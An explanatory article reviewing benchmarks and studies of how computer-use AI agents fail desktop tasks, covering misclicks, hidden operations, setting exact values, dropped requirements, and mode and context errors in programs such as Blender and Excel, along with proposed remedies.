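OpenAI released newer models in November 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among their improvements. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, also from November, has no ScreenSpot-Pro row. Its only computer-use benchmark is OSWorld 2.1, which tests whole tasks.

### Misclicks in specialist software

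Pointing errors remained common where the software was unfamiliar. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie et al., 2026) tested seven models on programs that materials scientists use, and 100 of the tasks required the agent to work through the graphical interface. The best model on these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 25%. Doubao-seed-1-8 completed 24%, and about 30% of its graphical runs that were inspected contained at least one pointing error. The agent recovered in half of those runs.

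In one of the failed runs, the agent had to arrange two spectra for comparison in Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray measurements of surfaces. Avantage has several toolbars with similar-looking icons. By step 20 the agent had loaded one spectrum. It then repeatedly clicked the wrong icons, and most of those clicks opened a new data grid. By step 40 there were 19 data grids, and the two spectra were still not side by side. The agent went on to use all 50 of its steps.

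Wu and colleagues classify this as a failure to locate the right element, and describe the agent's intended actions as valid. But a model that clicks slightly inaccurately would sometimes hit the right icon and sometimes its neighbours. Repeatedly opening the same unwanted kind of window looks more like the result of choosing the wrong icon. Instructions in the style of OSWorld-G's second version, which describe what the icon looks like, would show which explanation is right, because they would help a model that had chosen the wrong icon but not one that couldn't click accurately.

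If the runs Wu and colleagues inspected were typical, misclicks derailed about 15% of all Doubao's graphical runs, or roughly a fifth of the 76% that failed. If they inspected only failed runs, misclicks account for 15% of failures. They call pointing errors the most frequent failure in graphical tasks but give no comparable percentages for other kinds of failure. They also conclude that the poor results are "not a visual-grounding problem alone".

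Their test of hints supports that conclusion. JADE, a program for analysing X-ray diffraction, starts with a dialog that accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its data there gets stuck. Doubao completed 25% of the JADE tasks with a hint to close the dialog first, and 5% without the hints. In DigitalMicrograph, an electron-microscopy program, removing the hints lowered Doubao's completion rate from 20% to 0%. Some of those lost tasks may have been scoring errors, because the hint was to close a floating panel that can cover the file name the scoring program reads.

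MatToolBench's models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may well misclick less in these programs.

### How far a high score carries

Each ScreenSpot-Pro instruction names a visible target, and at least two annotators have checked that only one target fits it. A score of 92.7% therefore measures how often a model hits a control that someone else has already chosen and brought onto the screen. It doesn't measure whether the model knows how many clicks the control needs, where a drag should end, or when the program is ready for the click.

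The benchmark also counts all misses equally, even though clicking an empty part of the window only wastes a step, while clicking a neighbouring Delete button can delete the file. UI-TARS-1.5 averaged 61.6% overall but scored 79.6% in office software and 50.4% in creative software, so a user of Blender or Photoshop would have found it much less reliable than they would expect from the average.

A strong score on ScreenSpot-Pro makes bad aim a less likely explanation when an agent fails a task, because the benchmark's targets are smaller and more obscure than most of those in everyday tasks. Bad aim was a reasonable first guess when GPT-4o or OS-Atlas-7B failed in 2025, but it no longer is for GPT-6 Astra on an ordinary screen. Astra's remaining pointing errors are more likely in specialist programs, where choosing the right icon is the hard part.

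OpenAI's own results give a rough idea of the effect better aim now has on whole tasks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, misses on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by two thirds. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. That cut the missed credit by only a fifth, including any gain from better planning. GPT-5.6 Sol may already have been hitting nearly all the larger targets in OSWorld 2.0, leaving few misclicks to remove. Either way, GPT-6 Astra must lose most of its remaining credit on whole tasks for reasons other than aim.

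## Finding the operation and setting its value

Accurate clicking helps only an agent that knows what to click. In LibreOffice Impress, the settings for slide transitions are hidden until the user opens them, for example with the unlabelled Slide Transition icon at the edge of the window. In one test, GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had to add the "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a presentation. It understood the goal but took the wrong route, clicking the Slide menu at the top of the window and guessing at an entry there.

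*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses this run as an example of an agent that can't find a hidden operation. Agents that find the operation must still give it the right value, and many fail to.

### Four kinds of failure

Choi and colleagues sort agents' failures into four kinds: planning, reading the screen, working out which operations are available, and carrying out the action.

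| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or what counts as success | It should work on the second page but clicks the thumbnail of the third |
| Visual state misunderstanding | The agent misreads what the screen shows | It enters a formula under Total Hours instead of Total Earned |
| Hidden operation blindness | The agent misses an operation that only another action would reveal | To create a folder, it presses a shortcut that shows or hides the bookmarks bar |
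| Grounding error | The agent chooses the right target but misses it | Its click lands just beside a menu item |

"Grounding error" here has the narrow sense, a failure of pointing.

To measure how common each kind is, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks, with up to 50 steps for each. A language model then read the record of every run that fell short, including the agent's written reasoning, and attached every label that fitted. The grounding label was allowed only if the reasoning named the correct target, to separate missed clicks from clicks on the wrong thing. Cognitive failure appeared in 82.6% of the tasks, visual state misunderstanding in 73.1%, hidden operation blindness in 67.1% and grounding error in 27.5%.

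These are shares of all 316 tasks, including the successful ones. The agent's success rate was 18.3%, so practically every failed run had a cognitive failure, and the average failed run had about three of the four labels. The figures show how often a problem turned up somewhere in a run, but not how many runs would have succeeded without it. The paper gives no figure for how often the judge agreed with human readers.

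The pattern was very different on WebForge, a benchmark of web browser tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed one of 50 randomly chosen tasks. Grounding errors appeared in 70.0% of the tasks and hidden operation blindness in only 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to web pages usually showing their controls but packing many small ones together, while desktop programs put essential commands in menus, ribbons and keyboard shortcuts.

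The OSWorld figures also come from a weak set-up. The agent that Choi and colleagues tested could look back at only its three most recent screenshots and actions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports that the same model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. A better-equipped agent would probably not fail in the same proportions.

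### How often the operation is hidden

*Are We There Yet?*, the study of desktop agents for blind users, covers three weeks in which eight people who rely on screen readers gave commands to an agent on their own computers. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, and GPT-5, the model behind the agent, completed 52.5% of them. The researchers then replayed the commands with four other models, and four human annotators labelled the runs. In 21.4% of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts, the agent had missed a hidden path, meaning a control it could reach only through intermediate steps. The comparable share for GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld is much higher, at roughly four fifths of the failures.

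The models and tasks differ, and GPT-5 received a text description of the controls on the screen, but much of the gap probably comes from how the studies defined the failures. Choi and colleagues told their judge to count failures to find or carry out an operation behind a menu, a shortcut, a file picker or a Save As dialog, which covers a large part of what a desktop program does. The annotators in the blind-user study had separate labels for inventing a control and for following a familiar procedure without checking it against the screen. Their figure of one in five is the better guide to capable agents in office software.

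Agents in that study often handled the first layer of an interface but failed at the second. They could set Word's margins to Narrow, which appears as soon as the Margins menu opens, but not to custom values, which need a further dialog with several fields. In one custom-margin run, the agent reported that Word had no matching option. When a user wanted a 15-by-15 table, agents stopped at the largest size on the visible grid and never opened the dialog for bigger tables.

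An agent could also miss a visible control because it was following a familiar procedure. To insert a comment in Word, the model went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's documentation instructs, although the control was visible under Home. The annotators found this kind of error in 17.1% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts. Better recall of manuals may therefore not be enough, since a manual may describe a different layout from the one on the screen.

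### Past screenshots as a guide

An agent could instead learn where operations are from earlier runs. Some agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the relevant ones, and newer designs store screenshots as well as text. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from similar past runs. They then tried cropped screenshots, and finally their own system, AGMem (action-grounded visual memory). The table gives the share of OSWorld tasks that each version completed and the share in which the judge found each failure.

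| Set-up | Completed | Cognitive failure | Visual state misunderstanding | Hidden operation blindness | Grounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots reduced the first two failures and increased the other two. Choi and colleagues think a whole screen from a similar task helps the agent keep track of where it is, but also shows it irrelevant controls that make the relevant icon harder to find. In the slide transition task, the model with full screenshots correctly chose the Slide Transition icon but clicked at (1614, 489), 274 pixels to the left of the icon's centre.

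Part of the rise in grounding errors may reflect progress. The judge could label a failure as a grounding error only when the agent had chosen the right target, so an agent that chooses correctly more often has more chances to miss. The slide transition run failed with and without the screenshots, but the failure moved from finding the control to hitting it. Better target choice doesn't explain the rise in hidden operation blindness, which affected 37 more tasks. The agent may have copied steps from past runs that didn't fit the new task. The judge's instructions included a fifth label for that error, but the paper gives no rate for it.

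AGMem stores only the part of the screen that an action affected. To make an entry, it compares the screenshots before and after the action pixel by pixel and draws the smallest box around what changed. It then enlarges the box to the smallest panel, dialog or window that contains it. Each entry contains this crop, the action, and a short description of the subtask. The team built the entries from AgentNet, a collection of recorded computer-use sessions, after removing sessions with mistakes or wasted steps.

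At the start of a new task, a language model splits the instruction into subtasks, and AGMem selects a small pool of past sessions that together cover them. Before each action, AGMem retrieves the five steps from the pool that best match the current subtask and the area of the screen that last changed. Another model checks each action the agent proposes. If it detects that the agent has gone wrong, it blocks the action and retrieves past sessions that recovered from a similar mistake. When given AGMem's crops, the agent in the slide transition task clicked the centre of the icon.

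Cropping accounts for 5.4 of the 6.8 points that AGMem gained in success rate over full screenshots. The narrower retrieval and the recovery examples then cut visual state misunderstanding from 68.3% to 32.3% but added only 1.4 points, or about four tasks, which could easily be chance. If misreading the screen had been the only problem in those runs, far more of them would have succeeded.

Some of the improvement in the other columns is automatic, because a system that fails fewer tasks has fewer runs to label. Among failed runs, the share with grounding errors fell only slightly, from about 34% without memory to 31% with AGMem, and the share with hidden operation blindness fell from about 82% to 72%. On WebForge, AGMem and the agent without memory each completed one task in 50. Past experience can show an agent where an operation is, but the agent with the best memory still failed 73% of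 the OSWorld tasks.

### Why setting a value is harder than reaching it

Some DocOS agents opened the right panel but changed nothing in it. The step they missed often needs information that no label on the screen gives.

A slider shows this most clearly. The agent has to press on the handle, drag it, and let go at a point that it must work out for itself. If the track begins at pixel x₀ and is L pixels long, and its values run from v_min to v_max, the release point for the value v is

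x = x₀ + L · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

An agent can find a Save button by its name, but nothing on a slider marks the point for 77. On a 200-pixel track with values from 0 to 100, each pixel is half a unit, so letting go three pixels too far gives an error of 1.5. If the same track covers 0 to 1,000, each pixel is five units, and dragging can't reach most whole numbers.

*DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) tested models on 2,000 examples of highlighting text, selecting cells, resizing objects and moving sliders. The model sees one screenshot and gives a start and an end point for the drag. For a slider, the end point must fall within a 10-by-10-pixel box around the correct position. Every frontier model scored below 30% overall. A smaller Qwen model outperformed them all after training on the team's 3.5 million examples, which suggests that lack of practice is part of the problem.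 Public training data is far scarcer for drags than for clicks. However, the trained model had an advantage because the training and test examples came from the same generators.

The test is also stricter than real use. Most sliders ignore small vertical movements during a drag, but the test's box makes no allowance for them. A person also watches the number change while dragging and stops when it is right. *DragOn* allows one attempt from a still picture, and *ShowUI-π* (2025) criticises earlier drag benchmarks for omitting this feedback. An agent also lacks it when its harness performs the whole drag as one command, because the next screenshot arrives only after the release. The agent can still correct the value with a second drag, but this takes another step.

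Drags are too rare to explain most failures on the desktop. Bout and colleagues found that 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks need at least one drag, usually to select cells, highlight text or resize something.

Typing the number avoids the geometry but adds steps. *CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent creates a 25-minute timer called "Pomodoro Session" in the Windows Clock app. It opens the Timer tab, clicks the add button, clicks the minutes field, types 25, clicks the name field, types the name and clicks to save. Only one of these seven actions enters the number, and if the click before it misses the minutes field, the 25 goes somewhere else. Some fields keep the old digits alongside the new ones unless the agent selects the old ones first. The timer isn't created until the agent clicks to save, just as a change in GIMP needs a click on OK. In other programs, the last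 step is pressing Enter or clicking Apply.

Default values make a skipped field hard to notice. Most dialogs open with a usable value in every field, so an agent that skips one gets no error message. The resulting chart or margin looks acceptable, and the agent has little reason to go back.

### FineState-Bench

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents set values, separately from the rest of a task. Its 2,209 items come from desktop, web and mobile interfaces and cover 23 types of control. Each item has a screenshot, a control and an exact target state. For example, the agent has to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%, or select 25 December 2024 in a date picker. An approximate value counts as a failure.

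The model receives a still screenshot and outputs two points without operating any software. One point is on the control, and the other is where it would act to reach the target state. When the action is a drag, the second point is where it would end. Annotators drew boxes for both the starting and target states, around the whole control and around the smaller part that changes its setting. Four success rates are based on these boxes.

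| Measure | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| SR@Loc | The first point falls on the control |
| SR@Int | The second point falls on the part that changes the state |
| ES-SR@Loc | The first point falls on the control as it would be after the change, and the recorded state matches the target |
| ES-SR@Int | The second point falls on the state-changing part as it would be after the change, and the recorded state matches the target |

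The last measure is the main one. These are the averages over the three platforms for all eight models:

| Model | Found the control (SR@Loc) | Hit the part that changes it (SR@Int) | Exact state (ES-SR@Int) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| ShowUI-2B | 25.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
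| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Jedi-7B | 12.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| CogAgent-9B | 23.7% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

The best result on any platform was UGround's 32.8% on web pages. Even when they found the control, all eight models usually failed to choose the right place on it. Results depended heavily on the kind of control. UGround found 82.1% of the sliders but never chose the right place on one. It found 96.7% of the steppers, which have plus and minus buttons, and hit the right button on 80.0%. Both controls set a number, but only the stepper has a visible target to click.

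Ji and colleagues conclude that a model that hits the right part of a control usually reaches the exact state. Their test can't really show this, because it uses still screenshots, where no control moves, and takes the resulting state from the annotations. For six of the eight models, the last two columns are identical. The exact-state score therefore mostly measures whether a point fell inside a box, and a live slider might still stop at 77.2% instead of 77.7%.

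Another problem is that the results by type of control seem to cover only part of the benchmark. The slider percentages fit a set of 95 sliders, but the benchmark contains 291. All eight models score 0.0% on seven types, including dropdowns and date pickers, even for finding the control. These zeros may mark types that had no items in the part covered, although Ji and colleagues interpret the zeros for dates, times, colours, ratings and dropdowns as a persistent weakness. GPT-4o found 93.3% of the tabs in the same test, and it is hard to believe that eight models missed every dropdown.

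The team also tested whether models do better with a hint about where to act. A second model drew a box around the target region, and the tested model received the box, a written description of the control, or both. The description alone changed almost nothing. With both, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from an average of 10.0% to 25.8% when GPT-4o supplied the hint, and to 24.1% when it supplied its own. Gemini could apparently find many of these places when it had a separate step for doing so, but it still missed about three quarters of the items.

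Ji, Yang and colleagues (2025) released the first version of the benchmark in August 2025. It had 2,257 items and scored a single point for each. It reported 32.8% accuracy for the most advanced models, but not the 22.8% average that the 2026 paper also gives. For the 2026 version, two people independently labelled 200 of the items to check the annotations. They agreed on the target state for only 88.5% of the numeric controls, so even a perfect model would probably lose some points.

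The scores are a poor guide to what an agent built on a late-2026 model can do, because all of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025 and a live agent could correct a wrong value after seeing it. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) comes closer to current conditions. Its 146 tasks in scientific software include configuring simulations, and its 12 models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest agent scored about 70% on average and about 40% on the hardest set. Those tasks also require scientific judgement, and agents may use a command line, so badly set values could account for at most the missing 30%.

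### Requirements that drop out along the way

An agent can also set one value correctly and miss another that the user stated in the same sentence. In the blind-user study, an agent told to "insert a footer with the page number centered" reached the page-number settings and inserted the number, but aligned it to the right. When a user asked for Arial at size 14, agents sometimes changed the typeface but left the size unchanged. The annotators found a dropped requirement in 20.6% of the 431 commands that GPT-5 partly completed, and in 22.4% of partly completed commands across all five models.

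Some attempts failed because the agent chose a default option. When one user wanted a 3D pie chart, the menu showed both 2D and 3D versions, but the agent took the first, which was 2D. Requests for custom margins sometimes ended with Normal or Narrow margins. This kind of error appeared in 11.4% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts.

In the pie chart case, the agent had found the right menu and the correct option was in view, so the error did not come from a hidden operation or a difficult click. A 2D pie chart matches most of the request, so an agent that settles for a close match will accept it.

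This weakness may not disappear as models improve. GPT-5 was the most successful of the five models, yet it fell back on a default in 5.4% of all its commands, compared with 3.2% for the other four. This suggests that models better at reaching the right menu make this error more often, perhaps because weaker models fail before they have to choose a value. The conditions differed, however, since GPT-5 ran on the participants' own computers and the others on freshly opened applications.

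### Skills with blanks to fill in

One way to keep an agent from dropping requirements is to make each one a blank that it must fill in before it acts. CUA-Skill, which Chen and colleagues built at Microsoft, does this for Windows applications. It is a library of 478 small procedures, or skills, including 29 basic actions such as single clicks. Each skill names an application and a purpose, and lists its arguments (the blanks) with the values each can take. Some arguments have a fixed set of values, such as the items in a menu, while others accept any number, text or file path.

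The skill for inserting an Excel formula, for example, takes the cell and the function as separate arguments. In the blind-user study, agents sometimes got the formula wrong when a user wanted the average of B2 through B10 in cell D2. With the skill, the planning model still has to work out the formula, but it can't leave out the cell.

A skill also contains the route to the operation, stored as a graph whose edges are actions. To change a font colour in PowerPoint, the agent presses Alt+H, then F, then C to open the colour menu, clicks the colour, and presses Escape. The agent doesn't have to find the menu, and the colour is the only thing it has to click. The graph can include alternative branches for different application layouts or unexpected dialogs.

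At each step, the agent's planning model writes a few search queries and retrieves matching skills. It chooses either a skill or an ordinary click or keystroke, fills in the arguments and runs it. It stores a summary of what happened, including any failures, so it can avoid repeating them.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of desktop tasks in Windows:

| Planning model | Without skills | With skills |
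|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 6.54% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 19.60% | 28.10% |
| GPT-5 | 34.64% | 50.26% |

The strongest model gained the most in percentage points. GPT-5 needed some reasoning to use the library well. At its minimal reasoning setting, it completed 33.31% of the tasks with skills and 34.64% without them. Agents can also reach this level without the skill library. Agent S3, which also used GPT-5, scored 49.0%, although it had up to 50 steps per task and the CUA-Skill agent had 30.

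Dependable execution of each operation was clearly not enough for the agent to complete Excel tasks reliably. When Chen and colleagues ran artificial tasks made of ready-chosen skills with the arguments already filled in, the Excel tasks succeeded every time. In WindowsAgentArena, where the agent had to choose the skills and fill in the arguments itself, it completed 6 of 24 Excel tasks. The benchmark's tasks may also be harder and may need operations that the library lacks.

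Chen and colleagues didn't count dropped requirements, so the gain on WindowsAgentArena could come mostly from the ready-made routes. Arguments also capture only the requirements that the skill's author foresaw. If a skill for inserting page numbers has no argument for alignment, an agent using it will miss the instruction "centered" every time, unless it notices and sets the alignment with ordinary clicks.

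## Acting in the wrong mode or context

An agent that knows the right command and values can still get the wrong result, because the same keys do different things at different times. In Blender, Ctrl+B either rounds a shape's edges or marks out an area for rendering, depending on the mode, a part of the application state that changes what a click or key does. An agent makes a mode error when it performs an action that would be right in one mode while the program is in another. In a context error, the action does what the agent expects, but to the wrong window, sheet, object, field or selection.

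### Mode errors in people

Psychologists described mode errors long before computer-use agents existed. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined about 1,000 slips, which are actions that people perform without meaning to. Mode errors got their name from text editors with separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and made the damage impossible to undo.

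According to Norman, a mode error happens when a person misclassifies the situation and correctly carries out an action that suits a different one. One person picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Others tried to delete a file with their text editor's command for deleting a line. An agent's mode errors are hard to spot in a trajectory because every action looks right to a reader who shares the agent's mistaken belief about the mode.

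Two years later, Norman turned his analysis into advice for designers in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, he advised preventing mode errors by making a program's state clearly available to the user.

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, compared ways of preventing mode errors. Twelve experts in the text editor vi and twelve newcomers used a simplified version of the editor. The keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in its navigation mode and type letters in its insert mode. Participants had to insert a string of letters after every word in capitals while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds with a small task.

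Each person worked under four conditions. They changed mode either by pressing "i" to start inserting text and Escape to stop, or by holding down a foot pedal while inserting text. The screen either turned dark pink in insert mode or stayed white.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had about three times the effect. It accounted for 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors, against 4.1% to 4.8% for the pink screen. The pedal also helped people resume editing faster after an interruption, but the pink screen did not. The experts made slightly more errors than the newcomers.

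A second experiment, with 15 experts, tested whether the advantage came from using a foot or from having to hold the mode in place. One pedal changed the mode with each press, so the foot could then rest. People made about as many clear mode errors with it as with the keyboard, and far fewer with the pedal they had to hold down. Sellen and colleagues conclude that people keep track of a mode better when they actively maintain it.

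A computer-use agent gets only visual feedback, the weaker kind. It has to read the mode from the screenshot, as the participants did from the pink screen, and few programs make the mode as obvious. The closest equivalent to the pedal is a key held down during a single click, such as Ctrl to add an item to a selection. That mode ends with the action, so the agent has nothing to remember. But after the agent presses a key that switches modes, the program stays in the new mode until something changes it, and the agent can know this only from the screen or the record of earlier turns.

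### One action, two results

To see how a mode error arises, split the state s into the content c, such as the shapes in a 3D scene, and the mode m. An action a then takes the program from (c, m) to the new state T(c, m, a). Suppose the program is in mode m but the agent believes that it is in mode m′. The agent picks an action that would give the result it wants in m′. Its mistake does no harm if the action has the same effect in both modes, as Ctrl+S usually does. It causes a mode error when

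T(c, m, a) and T(c, m′, a) leave different content.

Context works in the same way, with the active window, the selection or the keyboard focus in place of m.

A mode, unlike the contents of the clipboard, usually leaves some trace in the screenshot, so Ω(c, m) and Ω(c, m′) differ somewhere, if only in one word of a header or the shape of the pointer. The agent has the information but must look for it, identify it as relevant, and remember it after the screen changes.

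A manual may omit the mode the software must be in at the start. An agent that follows the steps from a different mode can then perform each one correctly and still fail, a kind of error DocOS calls context misidentification.

### Bevelling an edge in Blender

Suppose a user asks an agent to bevel one edge of a cube open in Blender, which means replacing the sharp edge with a sloping or rounded strip. According to Blender's manual page *Bevel*, the user selects the edge, presses Ctrl+B, moves the mouse to widen the bevel, rolls the wheel to make it smoother, and clicks or presses Return to confirm.

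The Blender procedure works only in Edit Mode, but the steps do not include that requirement. It appears in a reference box at the top of the page, next to the menu path and the shortcut. People who know Blender do not need the box because "select an edge" already implies Edit Mode. An agent that receives only the steps, perhaps because a retrieval system split the page into passages, has to know or infer the mode.

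Blender's default is Object Mode, in which users move, rotate and scale whole objects. According to Blender's *Object Modes*, the Tab key switches Edit Mode on and off, and each mode has its own menus, tools and keyboard shortcuts. To bevel an edge, a user starting in Object Mode therefore presses Tab, presses 2 to select edges rather than points or faces, clicks the edge, presses Ctrl+B, moves the mouse and clicks to confirm.

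When these steps succeed, each one changes the screen. After Tab, the header of the 3D view shows Edit Mode and a new set of menus, and the cube's points and edges become visible. Clicking the edge highlights it. After Ctrl+B, the bevel's settings appear at the top of the view, and after the last click a flat strip replaces the sharp edge.

An agent that skips Tab is still in Object Mode. Clicking the edge selects the whole cube, which may already be selected, so the screen may not change. Ctrl+B then starts Render Region, which limits rendering to a rectangle that the user draws. Blender's *View Regions* lists this shortcut for all modes, although in Edit Mode the same keys start a bevel. If the agent drags the mouse to widen the bevel it thinks it has started, it draws the rectangle instead. If it moves the mouse and then clicks, as in the bevel procedure, it may draw nothing. Either way,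 the cube keeps its sharp edges.

| What the agent did before Ctrl+B | What Ctrl+B does | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed Tab and selected one edge | Starts a bevel on that edge | Bevel settings at the top of the view, then a strip along the edge |
| Stayed in Object Mode | Starts a render region | No bevel settings; a dotted red rectangle if the agent drags; the cube unchanged |
| Pressed Tab when Blender was already in Edit Mode | Starts a render region | The same, because Tab switched back to Object Mode |
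| Pressed Tab but left the whole cube selected | Bevels all 12 edges | Bevel settings, as expected, but every edge changes |

The last row shows a context error. The mode is right and the bevel settings appear, so an agent that checks only for those settings will miss the error. This mistake is easy to make because a newly added cube normally starts with all its edges selected.

The dotted rectangle confuses people too. *What's the mysterious red dotted line in Blender's viewport* (2020), a blog post, explains where it comes from and how to clear it with Ctrl+Alt+B. If the agent drew the rectangle while looking through the scene's camera, it limits the final render as well. An agent that notices its failed bevel and presses Tab could therefore bevel the edge correctly but leave the rectangle behind, and the user would later get a picture with most of the scene missing. A verifier that checked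 only the cube would pass the run.

Pressing Ctrl+B in Edit Mode also starts a temporary mode. Until the agent confirms or cancels the bevel, S selects the Segments setting, P selects the profile shape, and typing a number changes the active setting. Outside the tool, S scales the selection. If an agent hasn't confirmed the bevel and presses S and then 2 to double the selection's size, it will change the bevel's smoothness instead.

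An unchanged cube doesn't prove that the agent was in the wrong mode, either. Blender's *Bevel Edges*, from an older version of the manual, notes that the tool works only on edges with exactly two adjacent faces, so an edge on the rim of an open surface stays unchanged even in the right mode. The agent has to read the header to tell these cases apart, but the header is easy to overlook. O'Reilly's *Time for action*, a passage from a beginners' book on Blender, warns that newcomers will find it hard to tell which mode they are in.

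### A spreadsheet cell, selected or open for editing

Modes also exist in programs that people rarely think of as having them. In Excel, clicking a cell selects it, while double-clicking it or pressing F2 opens it for editing. The cell shows the same text either way, and the main difference in the sheet is a thin blinking cursor.

| Action | Cell selected | Cell open for editing |
|---|---|---|
| Type 5 | Replaces the cell's contents with 5 | Inserts 5 at the text cursor |
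| Press Delete | Empties the cell | Deletes one character |
| Press the right arrow | Selects the next cell | Moves the text cursor one character |
| Click another cell | Selects that cell | Ends the edit or, just after a + in a formula, inserts that cell's address |

Suppose cell A1 contains "Total" and the user wants "Total 2026". If the agent has selected the cell but not entered edit mode, typing " 2026" replaces "Total". The new entry looks plausible and no error message appears, much as when an agent fails to change a default value in a dialog.

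The last row of the table applies to agents that click elsewhere to finish typing. This is a harmless way to leave most text boxes, but in the middle of a formula it changes the formula. Sellen and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Finder, the Macintosh file browser. Typing usually has little effect when nothing is selected, but it may rename a file if one is selected.

### Why agents get the mode wrong

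An agent may be wrong about the mode because its input didn't show the mode, it misread the screen, it didn't know what the mode would do, or it lost track of something it had seen earlier. These causes need different remedies. For example, better vision can correct a misreading, but it can't help an agent that doesn't know what a mode does.

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on a flight-booking page covered by a privacy-consent dialog. The dialog was modal, meaning it blocked everything behind it until the user responded. The agent worked from an accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that operating systems provide for screen readers, flattened into a list. The list included both the dialog's buttons and the page's controls but didn't mark the page as blocked. The agent tried to use the controls behind the dialog and failed.

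When the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, attempted the task from screenshots, it recognised the dialog this time but kept missing the buttons until it ran out of steps. It succeeded only with a version of the list that put the dialog in a separate group. In that run, it first tried to close the dialog and, when that wasn't enough, turned on the necessary switches and confirmed.

In OS-MAP, a benchmark of everyday tasks on Ubuntu, one agent mistook the activities window for the Chrome browser and tried to search there. Ubuntu users search for and switch between programs in the activities window. The agent's action would have made sense in Chrome, but the screenshot showed which window it was.

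In another OS-MAP run, the agent had to resize something but first switched on theatre mode, a wide view for watching video, which hid the controls it needed. It presumably knew that theatre mode was on, since it had chosen the mode itself, but it seems not to have known that the mode hides those controls. A third agent needed the operating system's interface but failed to leave full-screen mode with a keyboard shortcut. It too may not have known that the mode hid what it needed, or it may not have known the right key.

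In the blind-user study, procedures that worked in Word sometimes failed in OneNote because the agent acted as if it were in Word. Norman's computer users made a similar mistake when they used a delete command from one program in another.

The same study has the clearest case of an agent losing track. An Excel user told the agent to create a new sheet and then switch back to the previous tab. The agent created the sheet but couldn't identify which one had been active before. Excel highlights only the current sheet, so the previous one was identifiable only from the earlier screenshot, which the agent had received. Similar failures followed pop-ups and temporary modes, when the agent had to return to what it had been doing. Such pop-ups and modes resemble the interruptions that Sellen and colleagues used to disorient people.

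### How common these errors are

I found no published count of agents' mode errors, though one may exist. The closest figure is from the blind-user study *Are We There Yet?*, which reports that GPT-5 lost track of the earlier interface context in 61 of its 597 unsuccessful attempts (10.2%). Across all five models, the share was 8.7%.

The true share of mode errors could be higher or lower than this figure, which includes cases such as the lost sheet, where the agent forgot a place rather than a mode, and leaves out agents that never noticed the mode. The annotators separately counted problems with tasks that span several applications, which accounted for 7.4% of GPT-5's failed attempts. Some of those were context errors, as when an agent copied a chart from Excel and pasted it in the wrong place.

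OS-MAP classifies the theatre and full-screen cases as tasks that require adapting to a changing or unexpected situation. The best agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 2.7% of these 115 tasks, while people completed 65.2%. UI-TARS-72B completed 14.0% of the tasks that needed only ordinary planning and 1.0% of the adaptive ones. The drop is consistent with agents coping badly when a program isn't in the state they expect, but the adaptive tasks are also harder for people and involve many difficulties besides modes. The results date from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

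### Telling the agent about focus, selection and blocked controls

Norman's advice to make the state clearly available applies to agents as well, and operating systems already provide a way to do this. A screen reader has to tell a blind user which field has the keyboard focus, which item is selected and whether a button is enabled. Programs provide this information through the operating system's accessibility interface, where an agent can read it too.

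TACTILE, the tool layer by Liu, Zhong and Shi, does this mainly on macOS. Before each action, it gathers the elements the application exposes, including each one's role, name, value, screen position and supported actions, and whether it is enabled, focused, selected or expanded. It adds any text it can recognise in the screenshot and gives the agent a short ranked list of possible targets. When a button supports a native press, the agent can press it directly instead of clicking a point on the screen. For targets with no accessibility data, TACTILE uses the position of recognised text, with ordinary visual control as the last resort.

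Each kind of state information prevents a particular mistake. An agent that knows which field has focus won't type a file name into the search box. One that sees that an edge, a paragraph or a row is still selected can clear the selection before pressing Delete. An agent can also infer from a disabled button that the program needs something else first.

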